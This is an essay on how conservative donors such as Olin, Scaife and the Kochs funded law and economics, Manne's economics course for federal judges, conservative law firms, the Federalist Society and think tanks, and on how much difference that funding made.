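In 2000 the Olin Foundation's staff noted proudly that 61 former Olin Fellows at Yale held posts at American law schools. Teles, in his book on the conservative legal movement, suspected that many of them would have succeeded anyway. David Bernstein, a law professor and former Olin Fellow at Yale, discussed the book on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, and thinks this is an understatement. Yale gave aid only according to need, so Olin's money replaced aid the school would have given the same students. Bernstein remembers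 no special seminars or duties, only an annual reception at a professor's house. He thinks the fellowships had little effect on anyone's career, and that the money they freed went to parts of the law school that Olin would have disliked.

Bernstein's experience weakens UCLA's charge of indoctrination, at least for Yale, but it also undermines the foundation's count of its successes. He allows that the scholarships may have persuaded sceptical professors to tolerate Olin's other activities, which included research grants and a faculty program he thinks was important. He also believes law and economics changed how law professors argue. He says a speaker who mentions "exploited workers" at a good law school can expect someone to ask for a definition, which probably wouldn't happen at a history conference.

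The field also moved away from what Olin had wanted. Teles says that moderate liberals came to dominate it and that it became so mathematical that other law professors found it hard to follow. The Harvard center's research included a critical study of staggered boards, which make it harder for shareholders to replace a company's directors. Yet Dorf on Law's *Reasoning With the Other Zealots While Under Attack* (2026) describes law and economics as a "hard right academic movement" that Olin pushed to create. That description fits Piereson's motives better than it fits what many of the scholars later wrote.

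When the Olin Foundation closed in 2005, the field lost its main funder. Three years later the Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, announced $10 million in initial grants to revive it. Robert Litan, who led the effort, had served in the Clinton administration and wanted to shift the field's attention from efficiency to growth. The field now had a new donor, but one that did not share Olin's politics. Stanford's program has also outlived the foundation by two decades. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* lists speakers for the 2025–26 academic year on subjects ranging from bankers' negligence to police body cameras.

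### The course for federal judges

Manne's center held its first Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. The institute ran once or twice a year until 1998, at first for three weeks and later for two. The center paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a future Supreme Court justice.

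The judges studied prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. Their teachers were well-known economists, including Milton Friedman on the right and Paul Samuelson on the left. A New York Times reporter who watched one session described classes that met six days a week, started at nine in the morning and sometimes ran until ten at night.

The center invited every federal judge to apply and admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue. This gave Ash and colleagues something close to a natural experiment.

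Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. To allow for changes that affected everyone, they measured these shifts against those of judges on the same court who took the course in a different year. They excluded judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions had followed a different trend before the course. Federal courts assign most cases at random, so the trained judges are unlikely to have simply received different cases. The researchers also found that trained judges were no more likely to sit on economics cases.

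To measure economics language, they used software that scores how close an opinion's vocabulary is to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". For votes, they looked at appeals involving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several labor agencies, along with a smaller set of cases that other researchers had coded by hand as liberal or conservative. They also looked at criminal sentences from the district courts, where trials take place.

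The table gives the main estimates by Ash and colleagues. "Short run" means within about six years of the course for the first three rows and about five years for prison sentences.

| Outcome | Short-run change | Change using all years | Observations in the short-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions | up 0.36 standard deviations | up 0.03, not distinguishable from zero | 5,267 |
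| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | up 16 percentage points | up 17 percentage points | 2,639 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | up 30 percentage points | up 5 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero | 800 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | up 6 percentage points | no estimate | 70,784 |

Ash and colleagues put the overall increase in economics language at about 0.3 standard deviations. It was larger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to most judges. The judges seem to have adopted the concepts but not the tools. Although Ginsburg later thanked Manne for demystifying regression analysis, the judges who took his course did not, on average, use more statistical language in their opinions, and may have used less.

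The increase in votes against regulators is the most important result for policy. The article's text puts it at about 15 percent, but the estimates are 16 or 17 percentage points. For example, Grady Jolly, a judge who had taken the course, wrote a 1993 opinion rejecting the EPA's plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion", and other courts have cited the opinion more than 200 times.

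The prison result is more surprising, because Manne's lecturers spent little time on criminal law. Economists of the period argued that the penalty for a crime, multiplied by the chance of being caught, should exceed what the criminal stood to gain. A judge who accepts this and thinks that few criminals are caught will want harsher sentences. The judges also gave sentences about 20 percent longer, although that estimate is less certain. The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for non-drug crimes and 5 points for drug crimes, though the drug estimate is statistically uncertain. The two estimates are too imprecise to show a difference, but Ash and colleagues link the gap to Friedman, who used his lectures to argue for legalising drugs.

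### How far to trust the results

Ash and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. One is that judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they took the course, so judges who were turning against regulators may have been more likely to sign up. This early shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, including one that allows each judge a separate trend, and the effect of the course remains. But they say they can't rule out self-selection.

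The results for language and agency votes also depend on how the researchers weight the data. The main analysis counts each judge's work in a given year equally, however many cases the judge heard. If every case counts equally, both results disappear. Ash and colleagues reply that this gives the most weight to busy courts and to later years, when the effect on language was weaker, and that both results hold if they only limit the most extreme weights. The prison result doesn't depend on weighting, but they can't rule out that the judges' sentencing had begun to change before the course.

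When judges who never attended are added to the comparison, the effect on language disappears, but the effects on agency votes and prison remain. The design is also suited only to short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually take the course too.

The size of the agency result is also somewhat doubtful. The study's appendix gives the average rate of votes against these agencies as 87 percent. If trained judges started near that level, a rise of 16 points would have them voting against the agencies almost every time. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

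The queue is important to the design, and much of what we know about it comes from a 1999 history by Henry Butler. Butler was not a neutral observer, since he had been an Olin Fellow at Manne's center, as the University of Miami notes, and later directed it. Ash and colleagues, however, ran their own check and found that the party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict when the judge attended.

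A 2018 draft of the study, covered in The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*, attributed 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course and found that trained judges influenced their colleagues. The later version puts the share at about 10 percent and finds little evidence of influence on colleagues.

Even the 10 percent is uncertain. Ash and colleagues get it by multiplying the 5-point rise in conservative votes over all years by the 40 percent of circuit judges who attended. That gives 2 points of the 20-point total rise since the mid-1970s. They chose the 5-point figure because it was their most cautious estimate, but they can't distinguish it from zero.

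The study still provides unusually good evidence that a course can change what officials do. Few donors have comparable evidence for a think tank or a magazine. The best-supported claim is that the course led some judges to rule against regulators more often for at least a few years.

### Fast judges and slow scholarship

The judges changed within a few years of a course that lasted two or three weeks, but the ideas they learned had taken decades to develop. The University of Chicago Law School traces its teaching of economics to the 1933–34 school year, when the economist Henry Simons gave an informal seminar there. Litan dates the start of the movement to Chicago in the late 1940s. Gary Becker published his economic theory of crime in 1968, and Posner's work on negligence appeared in 1972. Manne welcomed his first judges in 1976, more than forty years after Simons's seminar.

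Olin paid for almost none of this early work, since its political giving began only in 1973. Charles Walgreen's gift to the University of Chicago in the 1930s deserves more credit, and the Urban Institute says it helped to spur the Chicago school of economics. Olin's own wait for results was much shorter. It made its first grant to Manne in 1974, the first judges came two years later, and according to the study, their decisions began to change soon after. Olin could move this quickly because the scholarship already existed and Manne knew how to teach it.

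Most of Olin's spending on law schools came too late to explain the early effects on judges. The Harvard center opened in 1985 and the Stanford program in 1987, when the judges' course had already been running for about a decade. The money for law schools supported a slower route, in which students learn some economics, become clerks and lawyers, and sometimes become judges years later. From 1985 on, about one former Olin Fellow a year won a Supreme Court clerkship. Ash and colleagues didn't measure this route, but they note that some younger judges may have skipped Manne's course because they had already studied the subject in law school.

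Scholarship could also reach the courts by other routes. In 1975 Areeda, the Harvard professor whom Olin's trustee later approached, and a colleague published an article on predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors. Six years later Irving Kaufman, a federal appeals judge, relied on it in an opinion that explained marginal cost at length. Kaufman hadn't taken Manne's course, but another judge on the case had taken it in 1979. The course may therefore have influenced the opinion indirectly, though Kaufman could also have learned about the article from the lawyers or his clerks.

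### The dispute over who paid

The judges' course drew criticism almost from the start. In 1980 The Washington Post reported that 105 corporations, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer, were contributing to Manne's center and were regularly involved in cases before federal judges. Most of the judges it quoted said that they hadn't known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions.

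Manne had sought this money openly. He once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that emphasized antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing, and all eleven paid. Ash and colleagues tried to find out whether these donors got what they wanted, but their main sample had only about 100 antitrust cases, and the results were mostly too noisy to tell.

Critics called the courses propaganda. Manne replied that they were nonpartisan and helped judges understand difficult cases, and he pointed to liberal lecturers such as Samuelson. George Priest, a Yale professor who often taught for Manne, had a less flattering explanation for including liberals: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." According to Butler, Samuelson usually talked about personal investing. Conservatives taught most of the material relevant to policy.

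Mayer describes the courses as popular free vacations, with a few hours of lectures followed by golf and swimming. But Thomas Curran, a district judge, had not expected so much work, and said his wife complained that she saw no more of him there than at home. The hours the Times reporter described support his account, at least for the early courses. Later courses were shorter, but a typical one still had 21 hours of lectures and about 500 pages of required reading, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

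Some of the strongest praise came from judges who disliked the lecturers' politics. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but said they had taught him that social good has a cost, which he now weighed against the benefit. Manne's defenders think education should do this, while his critics think it shows how a conservative idea could win over a liberal judge who would otherwise have resisted it. Ash and colleagues, who are less alarmed than the critics, argue that judges would have seen through openly biased material and that they found economics persuasive because its methods limit what an economist can claim.

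Butler used to tell the judges that if they were doing their jobs properly, there shouldn't be many different results in their cases. The changes Ash and colleagues found in votes and sentences suggest he was wrong. They don't show that the new decisions were worse, and a separate study of antitrust cases found that parties were less likely to appeal the decisions of judges who had taken the training. The rise in sentences, if it is real, more likely came from the ideas than from gratitude to the sponsors, since oil and drug companies had little to gain from longer prison sentences for ordinary criminals.

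It is still an open question whether companies with cases before the courts should pay to educate the judges. Manne adopted the first-come rule so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting particular judges for his donors, but the rule did not limit the donors' influence on what he taught. Such sponsorship continued after his course ended. Mayer cites a Center for Public Integrity count of about 185 federal judges who attended seminars with conservative sponsors between 2008 and 2012. The leading sponsors included the Charles Koch Foundation, ExxonMobil and Pfizer, and several sponsors had cases before the courts.

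## The Federalist Society and the conservative law firms

The judges who took Manne's course could apply what they had learned only if someone brought them suitable cases. In the early 1970s, nearly all the nonprofits that sued over public policy were liberal. Conservative donors funded rival law firms, but most of the early ones disappointed them.

### The first firms

In 1973 several lawyers left California Governor Ronald Reagan's administration and opened the Pacific Legal Foundation in Sacramento. Liberal groups had been suing to stop Reagan's changes to welfare. Edwin Meese, then Reagan's chief of staff, recalls in a history from the Atlantic Legal Foundation that "there were no resources on the other side" to speak for taxpayers. Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* reports that Pacific's first president, Ronald Zumbrun, got his start-up money from J.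 Simon Fluor, a builder of oil refineries and pipelines. Zumbrun then approached conservative foundations and California businessmen.

By 1978 an umbrella group had extended the idea to other regions by setting up six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington. Southworth (2005), in *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, drew on interviews with 72 lawyers who worked for conservative and libertarian groups, and named Olin, Sarah Scaife and the J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust among the early funders. The conservative firms also took money directly from businesses, unlike the liberal firms, which relied heavily on the Ford and Rockefeller foundations.

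Teles's 2008 history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, has a chapter on the failure of these firms. According to the Claremont Review of Books' summary of the chapter, the firms refused to specialise, stayed away from Washington, and mostly wrote friend-of-the-court briefs in cases that interested their business patrons.

A friend-of-the-court brief is an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. It costs much less than a lawsuit, and a firm that files many of them can tell donors it is involved in many cases. But the firm doesn't choose the client, gather the facts or decide which question to put to the court. Liberal firms more often brought their own cases and did all of this themselves.

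The business donors caused a different problem. Companies often like regulation that keeps out their competitors, so a firm that depends on them can't always argue for free markets. Citron (2008), in *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice*, retells Teles's best example. In the early 1980s, the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver sued over an exclusive cable television franchise that a city had granted to a local businessman. One of its lawyers thought the case was ideal for promoting free markets. But businessmen dominated the board, and some from Colorado supported the franchise, so the firm dropped the suit.

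Conservatives who disliked federal power had thought it natural to base their law firms outside Washington. One lawyer told Southworth this was "insane", because the Environmental Defense Fund got results from informal lunches with the head of the EPA, and nobody in Sacramento could do the same. Another said conservatives had mistaken the consumer advocate Ralph Nader for a man with an opinion about everything, when his network included specialists who worked only on car safety.

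Many of Southworth's interviewees ran newer groups that had competed with the first firms for money, so they had a reason to be harsh. The Pacific Legal Foundation did better than the general verdict suggests. Within a year of opening, it began suing government agencies on behalf of California property owners instead of defending the state. According to Decker, its campaign against the California Coastal Commission lasted a decade and ended in a Supreme Court victory in 1987, fourteen years after Pacific opened. The Court ruled that the commission could not demand public access across private land in exchange for a building permit. The victory didn't win over California voters, and in the 1990s a Republican governor signed a bill that increased the commission's power.

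### The Horowitz report

Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who later worked in Reagan's budget office, persuaded the Scaife Foundation to pay for a study of the conservative firms. When he reported in 1980, the oldest of the firms was seven years old.

Horowitz wrote that the movement would make "no substantial mark" on American law while it remained an adjunct of businesses that could afford their own lawyers. Representing such businesses was also awkward under tax law, because a public interest law firm qualified as a charity only if it represented people whose financial stake was too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Companies like Fluor's hardly fitted that description. Horowitz also thought the firms filed too many friend-of-the-court briefs, ignored the elite law schools and mostly employed "appallingly mediocre" lawyers. He exempted Pacific and Mountain States from many of these criticisms,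 although Mountain States dropped its cable case soon afterwards.

Horowitz told the foundations to stop supporting most of the existing firms and instead fund groups that could plausibly claim to speak for people without a voice and would take cases in which a large institution had treated an individual unfairly. He wanted these groups staffed with law review editors and former judicial clerks. He thought law students saw only two careers, serving the public by enlarging government or selling out to a private firm, and that conservatives had offered them no alternative. He also complained that the movement had no say in the selection of judges.

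Daley (2024) argues in *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* that Horowitz's report explains the right's later success in the courts better than the document liberals usually blame, Lewis Powell's 1971 memorandum. Powell wrote it shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, urging the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to fight for business in court. Daley, a critic of the movement, has a good case when it comes to the law firms. The first firms largely did what Powell had asked, with business money, and Horowitz's report explains why this didn't work.

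Conservative donors were patient about changing the law, but in the 1980s they withdrew support from many of the first firms after about a decade. One lawyer remembered a "sense of crisis" among donors who felt they hadn't got their money's worth. Program officers at Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson began to coordinate their grants to legal groups. Following Teles's account, Philanthropy Daily describes their method as "spread betting", making small grants to many people and expecting most to fail.

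### The second generation

The first of the two best-known replacements, the Center for Individual Rights, did not open until 1989. Its founders were two veterans of the Washington Legal Foundation, an older conservative firm. Clint Bolick and William Mellor, who had both worked at Mountain States, founded the second, the Institute for Justice, in 1991. According to Philanthropy Daily, they had spent over a decade refining their idea. If so, the early grants partly paid for their experience of working at a firm that didn't function well. The Daily Journal's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* says the mistakes of the 1970s took more than a decade to correct, which fits these dates.

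Both new firms kept their distance from business and brought their own cases. The Institute for Justice also chose clients who would appeal to the public, such as African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers whom licensing rules kept out of work. Its founders had studied the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had picked its clients with similar care in the years before the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional.

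The Institute lost its most famous case, *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a redevelopment project. The decision was so unpopular that many states passed laws restricting such takings. A funder who had paid for a court victory would have counted *Kelo* as a failure. The Institute later won other cases, including one in 2020 in which the Court ruled 5–4 that Montana could not exclude religious schools from a tax-credit scholarship program.

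The Center for Individual Rights cared more about strong legal arguments than sympathetic clients. In 1995 it won *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia*, in which the Supreme Court held that a public university could not deny student funds to a group for being religious.

Both firms also changed what conservatives asked of judges. The first conservative firms had wanted courts to leave elected officials alone, but the new firms wanted courts to strike down laws that interfered with property, work or speech. Teles, quoted in City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, saw power moving away from "the movement's material base" towards people with cultural and intellectual motives. The new firms had to rely on donors who cared about the principle and had little financial stake in the case.

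Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, argues that the newer firms haven't brought enough follow-up cases to make governments obey the precedents they win. These cases are routine and get little attention, and liberal groups have many more lawyers to bring them. Somin also thinks Teles paid too little attention to religious conservatives, who wanted the courts to allow more government action on abortion and pornography. Some lessons from the libertarian firms may not apply to them.

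These groups also faced limits on how they could spend their money. Legal organisations got a larger share of their grants as general support than most grantees did, but a lawyer told Southworth in 2002 that it was getting "harder and harder" to raise general operating money on a broad statement of purpose, as he could in the early days. Donors now wanted "a pretty well-defined product". The funding had fewer restrictions when the firms were weaker, which gives little support to the case for unrestricted funding, though it doesn't show that such funding made them weak.

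### How the Federalist Society began

While donors were still reading Horowitz, law students started something close to what he had recommended. In 1981 Steven Calabresi and other students set up a small conservative debating society at Yale, encouraged by professors Ralph Winter and Robert Bork. Two of Calabresi's college friends, Lee Liberman and David McIntosh, started a chapter at the University of Chicago the same year, with Antonin Scalia as their faculty adviser.

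In April 1982 the two groups held a conference on federalism at Yale. About seventy students came from other schools, and the Olin Foundation paid part of their travel costs. The Institute for Educational Affairs, a grantmaker chaired by Irving Kristol, also gave money. The national organisation grew out of this meeting. Olin then helped the organisation open chapters at other law schools and paid for a speakers' bureau to supply them with debaters.

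The sums were small. *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (Cady, 2016) reports that the Society had raised a total of $103,000 by October 1983, more than half of it from Olin and Kristol's institute. Over two decades Olin gave the Society more than $5.5 million, about a twelfth of what the foundation spent on law and economics. Scaife and Bradley also contributed, and members paid dues. Eugene Meyer, the Society's longtime president, has said that without Olin it "might not exist at all".

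*Underappreciated Lessons From Philanthropic Support of the Federalist Society*, a commentary from the conservative Capital Research Center, draws a more modest lesson for donors, which is that the students had already decided what they wanted to do and the donors noticed and helped them. The dates support this reading. Daley credits the Horowitz report with the Society's existence, but the report better explains why the foundations were ready to say yes when the students asked.

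### Debates without official positions

The Society's chapters invite speakers to debate legal questions, often a conservative against a liberal. The organisation doesn't endorse candidates or judicial nominees, take positions on policy, or bring lawsuits.

The Society's founders had practical reasons for these limits. They remembered that Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative student group, had split in 1969 when its libertarians walked out. An official position on drugs or abortion could have divided the Society similarly. The founders also hoped to attract moderate students, who might come to a debate but would avoid a rally. And in a law school where conservatives were rare, a debate let them show that they could match the faculty in argument.

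The Society's policy of taking no official positions had its hardest test in 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel, to the Supreme Court. Before she withdrew, members divided bitterly over whether she was qualified or conservative enough. Because of the policy, the Society didn't have to choose between them.

Critics doubt that the organisation is as neutral as this suggests. Heilbrunn (2010), reviewing Teles's book, questions whether anyone can separate the Society from its members as neatly as Teles does. The Society was less restrained about the American Bar Association, which had rated judicial nominees for decades. After the Senate rejected Bork for the Supreme Court in 1987, the Society set out to show that the association had a liberal bias.

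### From jobs to judgeships

The Society became useful to Republican administrations almost immediately. Reagan's administration and the judges he appointed hired all of the Society's founders. Teles thinks this taught ambitious young lawyers that being openly conservative, once riskier than staying cautious, could now help their careers.

A former official in George W. Bush's administration told Teles that Federalist Society membership was worth looking at because most law professors were liberal, so a student who joined, and especially one who helped lead the Society, risked their disapproval. Membership was therefore a "costly signal", one that is hard to fake because sending it requires some sacrifice. The official also checked whether candidates went to the Society's monthly lunches and to the annual barbecue of Ted Olson, a prominent member. Heilbrunn questions whether anyone suffered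 for going to a barbecue. He has a point, and joining must have become less risky as the Society grew and membership began to lead to good jobs. The lunches may have mattered because they showed who kept attending.

The network also helped fill the courts, but a secure conservative majority on the Supreme Court took much longer. The table shows the number of years since the 1982 conference.

| Date | Event | Years since the conference |
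|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Students hold the first national conference | 0 |
| By 1989 | The Reagan administration and its judges have hired the founders | up to 7 |
| 1987 | The Senate rejects Bork, and membership then rises sharply | 5 |
| 1997 | The first Olin Fellows begin | 15 |
| 2001 | The George W. Bush administration begins to recruit heavily from the Society | 19 |
| 2005 | Members split over Miers | 23 |
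| 2017 | Neil Gorsuch joins the Supreme Court | 35 |
| 2018 | Brett Kavanaugh joins the Court | 36 |
| 2020 | Amy Coney Barrett joins, giving Republican appointees six of the nine seats | 38 |

Scalia reached the Supreme Court in 1986, but he was already an eminent professor and judge who had helped the students, so his appointment is weak evidence of what the Society could do. The last three appointments are better evidence, because Leonard Leo, then one of the Society's senior executives, advised Donald Trump on whom to choose. He did so in a personal capacity, so the Society kept its rule against endorsing nominees, at least formally.

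As late as 2008, a careful observer could not have been confident of this outcome. Teles concluded that year that conservatives had learned to compete with the liberal legal network but had not replaced it. The Claremont reviewer expected Barack Obama to reduce the influence of the Society's members on the federal courts if he won the election. The Society was then 26 years old, and Olin, its most important early funder, had been closed for three years. A funder can prepare candidates for court vacancies but can't create them, and the majority arrived in 2020, after three seats had come open for Trump to fill in a single term.

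Trump has since turned on the people who helped him choose judges. In May 2025, the day after a federal trade court ruled against most of his tariffs, he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the Society had given him bad advice on judicial nominations. He also called Leo a "sleazebag".

The quarrel reflects what the Society had selected for. Peter Canellos, who has written a book on the conservative legal movement, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that its early members sincerely believed judges must decide within "a strict constitutional framework". A judge who believes this will sometimes rule against the president who appointed her. The donors of the 1980s would probably have considered that a success, but it gives a president who wants loyalty a reason to look elsewhere for judges.

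### The Olin fellowships

The Society had less success in law schools, where it started. In 1996 Piereson asked Meyer what might change the ideological balance of law faculties. Meyer knew that candidates for teaching jobs needed published articles, which practising lawyers had no time to write. He thought the existing fellowships favoured the left. The two men created the John M. Olin Fellowships, which began in 1997. Fellows spend a year at a leading law school with few duties except writing. By 2016 they received $60,000 and health insurance. The Searle Freedom Trust took over most of the cost after Olin closed.

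These fellowships went to a handful of people each year who already had law degrees, unlike the student aid at Yale that David Bernstein thought had made little difference. They also had a narrower purpose, which was to get conservatives teaching constitutional law and other public law subjects, where the Society thought law schools were least willing to hire them.

Cady studied the fifty people who held the fellowship from 1997 to 2011. She was a law student writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, the Society's official journal, but her findings are not especially flattering. Of the 48 fellows who did not teach abroad, 32 had reached tenured or tenure-track posts at American law schools. In roughly the same period, 12 percent of all applicants for such jobs succeeded.

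Cady recognises that this comparison makes the program look better than it was. About a quarter of the fellows had clerked at the Supreme Court, and 34 of the fifty had degrees from five law schools. Many would have found teaching jobs anyway. All the fellows she interviewed gave the program at least some of the credit, and one said he would probably not have become an academic without it. But they were likely to speak well of a program that had paid them a year's salary to write.

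The fellows also did best in law and economics, where conservatives needed the least help. Of the 13 who specialised in it, 11 became professors, compared with about 60 percent of the others. Only 14 of the 32 professors taught public law. Cady lists six of them at one of the fourteen highest-ranked schools. She puts the median rank of a fellow's first school at 25th, but she leaves out nine schools that were unranked or below 100th. Counting them at the bottom of the ranking lowers the median to about 33rd. Some fellows without tenure also hid their politics from colleagues, which is unlikely to have helped spread conservative ideas.

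Professorships may be the wrong thing to count, though. The study describes Carrie Severino, a 2008 fellow, as having lost interest in academic life. She had gone to work for the Judicial Crisis Network, which campaigns for conservative judicial nominees. Steven Menashi, a 2009 fellow who also had no teaching post, became a federal appeals judge in 2019. The successes included Amy Coney Barrett, a 2001 fellow who had clerked for Scalia and taught at Notre Dame, a school outside the top fourteen. She joined the Supreme Court four years after the study came out.

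## Think tanks and the Koch network

The former congressional aides who started the Heritage Foundation wanted to give lawmakers and reporters short papers on current issues. They knew that a member of Congress who has to vote next week can't wait for a law professor to publish. The papers were quick to read, but only people who had already spent years on missiles or Medicare could write them in time. Heritage therefore needed money for permanent staff more than money for any particular report.

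### Scaife and the Heritage Foundation

Joseph Coors usually got the credit for launching Heritage because he put up the first $250,000, but people at Heritage knew that Scaife was the larger donor. In their count of Scaife's giving for the Washington Post, Kaiser and Chinoy (1999) found that he had given more than twice as much as Coors's initial gift within two years. By 1999 his total was over $23 million.

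*Buying a Movement* lists about $900,000 from Scaife as seed money for Heritage. But *Citizen Scaife* (Rothmyer 1981) gives almost the same figure as his contribution to a single year's budget, about seven years after Heritage opened. The later date is more plausible, since Heritage's total income in 1976 was only about $1 million.

The table shows how much Heritage and the Cato Institute depended on their main donors. The Heritage figures come from Kaiser and Chinoy and from Rothmyer, and the Cato figure comes from *Buying a Movement*.

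| Year | Donor and think tank | Gift | Income or budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Scaife to Heritage | $420,000 | $1.0 million | 42% |
| About 1981 | Scaife to Heritage | nearly $900,000 | $5.3 million | 17% |
| 1990 | The Kochs to Cato | $1.75 million | $3.2 million | 55% |
| 1998 | Scaife to Heritage | $1.3 million | $43 million | 3% |

Scaife's 1998 share is a little misleading because Heritage's twenty-fifth anniversary campaign brought in more than $40 million that year, according to The Nation's *$1 Billion for Conservative Ideas* (1999). His share would have been larger in an ordinary year, but he had clearly become one donor among many. His foundation still gave Heritage another $1.3 million in 2020, forty-six years after his first gift, according to InfluenceWatch.

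Heritage had its best opportunity in the eleven weeks between Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980 and his inauguration. Reagan needed plans for every department and people to carry them out, and Heritage could offer both. Its staff had begun *Mandate for Leadership*, a very long set of policy recommendations, before the election, and according to Rothmyer, Heritage supplied eleven members of Reagan's transition team. *Buying a Movement* calls *Mandate for Leadership* a blueprint for the administration, which probably goes too far, since Reagan had already campaigned on tax cuts and a stronger military. The recommendations are more likely to have mattered on the many smaller questions that a campaign never settles.

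Think tanks also gave officials somewhere to work after they left government. AEI gave posts to Jeane Kirkpatrick, Robert Bork and Dick Cheney, among others, and Heritage did the same for Edwin Meese and William Bennett. Keeping a former cabinet secretary in Washington policy work until his party won again required longer-lasting support than a grant for a single report.

People can easily give these institutions too much credit, and the institutions often encouraged it. In 1979 the Senate was considering SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. Rothmyer counted at least eight studies critical of the treaty from groups with substantial Scaife funding, and Heritage's public relations director said that its press briefing "really kicked off the debate". The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter then asked the Senate to put off the vote, and the Senate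 never ratified the treaty. The studies may have weakened support for the treaty before then, but the invasion would have been enough to stop it.

Scaife also spent a lot on projects that failed. Kaiser and Chinoy cite the Capital Legal Foundation, which received at least $1.7 million from him between 1977 and 1987 and then folded. His staff's efforts to introduce grantees to one another seem to have had a more lasting effect. In 1973 his chief aide brought some of them together in California, where one guest was delighted to meet allies he had never heard of. Heritage later used Scaife's money to compile a directory of conservative organisations. By 1999 the directory listed 300 groups, 111 of which had received Scaife grants.

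### The Kochs at Cato and George Mason

Scaife mostly supported institutions that other people ran, while the Kochs preferred to build their own. Charles Koch helped found Cato in 1977, and in 1990 the family still supplied more than half its budget. Edward Crane, Cato's president, said that losing the Kochs "would not be a devastating blow", which is hard to believe given what happened to AEI when two of its funders left in 1986.

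Charles Koch also founded the Mercatus Center with Richard Fink, an economist who became his closest adviser. The center trains students and publishes policy research. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink 2012) dates the center to 1978, while *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez 2016) dates the Kochs' support for it at George Mason University from 1980. The dates probably differ because Mercatus began at Rutgers University under another name.

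The Institute for Humane Studies, which the Kochs had backed since the 1970s, also settled at George Mason and later ran a website listing jobs and internships with libertarian causes. By 2015 the Koch foundations had spent nearly $150 million on academic programs at 307 colleges and universities, about a third of it at George Mason. Henry Manne's center was there too, so a student could find a sympathetic professor, a fellowship and a first job without leaving the area.

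### *Losing Ground* and the welfare law

Think tanks' favorite story about themselves is about *Losing Ground*, a 1984 book by Charles Murray, then a little-known political scientist. The Manhattan Institute, a small policy institute in New York, sponsored the book. Twelve years later, Congress ended the main federal program of cash welfare for poor families.

The institute paid for and promoted the work of Murray and several other free-market authors, according to Reason's *Spotlight* profile of its president, William Hammett. The Olin and Scaife foundations were among the book's backers. Scaife had supported the institute from its early days, when it was called the International Center for Economic Policy Studies. Rothmyer lists $150,000 from him by 1981, a small sum by his standards.

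Murray argued that the social programs of the 1960s and 1970s had made life worse for the poor. He asked readers to imagine a young, unmarried couple expecting a child. In 1960, they do best if they marry and the man keeps a badly paid job. By 1970, benefits are higher and the couple can live together unmarried without losing them, so relying on welfare makes sense for both. Murray thought such couples were responding sensibly to bad incentives, and that millions of these choices had increased unemployment and the number of children without fathers at home. He proposed abolishing nearly all federal support for people of working age.

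Hammett's institute aimed the book at journalists because, as Mone (2002) explains in *How Think Tanks Achieve Public Policy Breakthroughs*, they could change the terms of the debate. Mone, who succeeded Hammett as president, admits that others had already said antipoverty programs hurt the poor, but thinks nobody had assembled the data in a form that journalists would use. The approach worked fast. According to the press list kept by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on conservative and other writers, Newsweek ran a column on the book in September 1984, and by the following April The Washington Post was covering the "battle" over it. Miller, in *Happy Birthday M.I*, gives Hammett's marketing much of the credit, though Miller joined the institute only in the early 1990s.

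Specialists were less impressed by Murray's *Losing Ground*. In August 1985, researchers at the University of Wisconsin published a rebuttal (McLanahan, Cain and colleagues, 1985). Some of Murray's opponents questioned his choice of data and others his interpretation, according to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Are we Losing Ground?* (1985). A common objection was that inflation had reduced the value of welfare benefits since the early 1970s, yet the share of children living with one parent had kept rising. If generous benefits were the main cause, that trend should have slowed. The objection was strong, but the book still set the terms of the debate.

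Politicians turned to the book later. Mone's best evidence that it led to the 1996 law is President Clinton's remark that Murray had done the country a service and that his analysis was "essentially right". A fuller version in a 1994 document from Clinton's welfare working group, excerpted by Contemporary Thinkers, includes two reservations that Mone omits. Clinton also said that he and Murray had often disagreed, and he then questioned whether Murray's prescription was right.

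The law Clinton signed in August 1996 was also much milder than Murray had wanted. It replaced the old program with fixed grants to the states, required many recipients to work, and generally limited federal cash aid to five years, but it kept food stamps and Medicaid.

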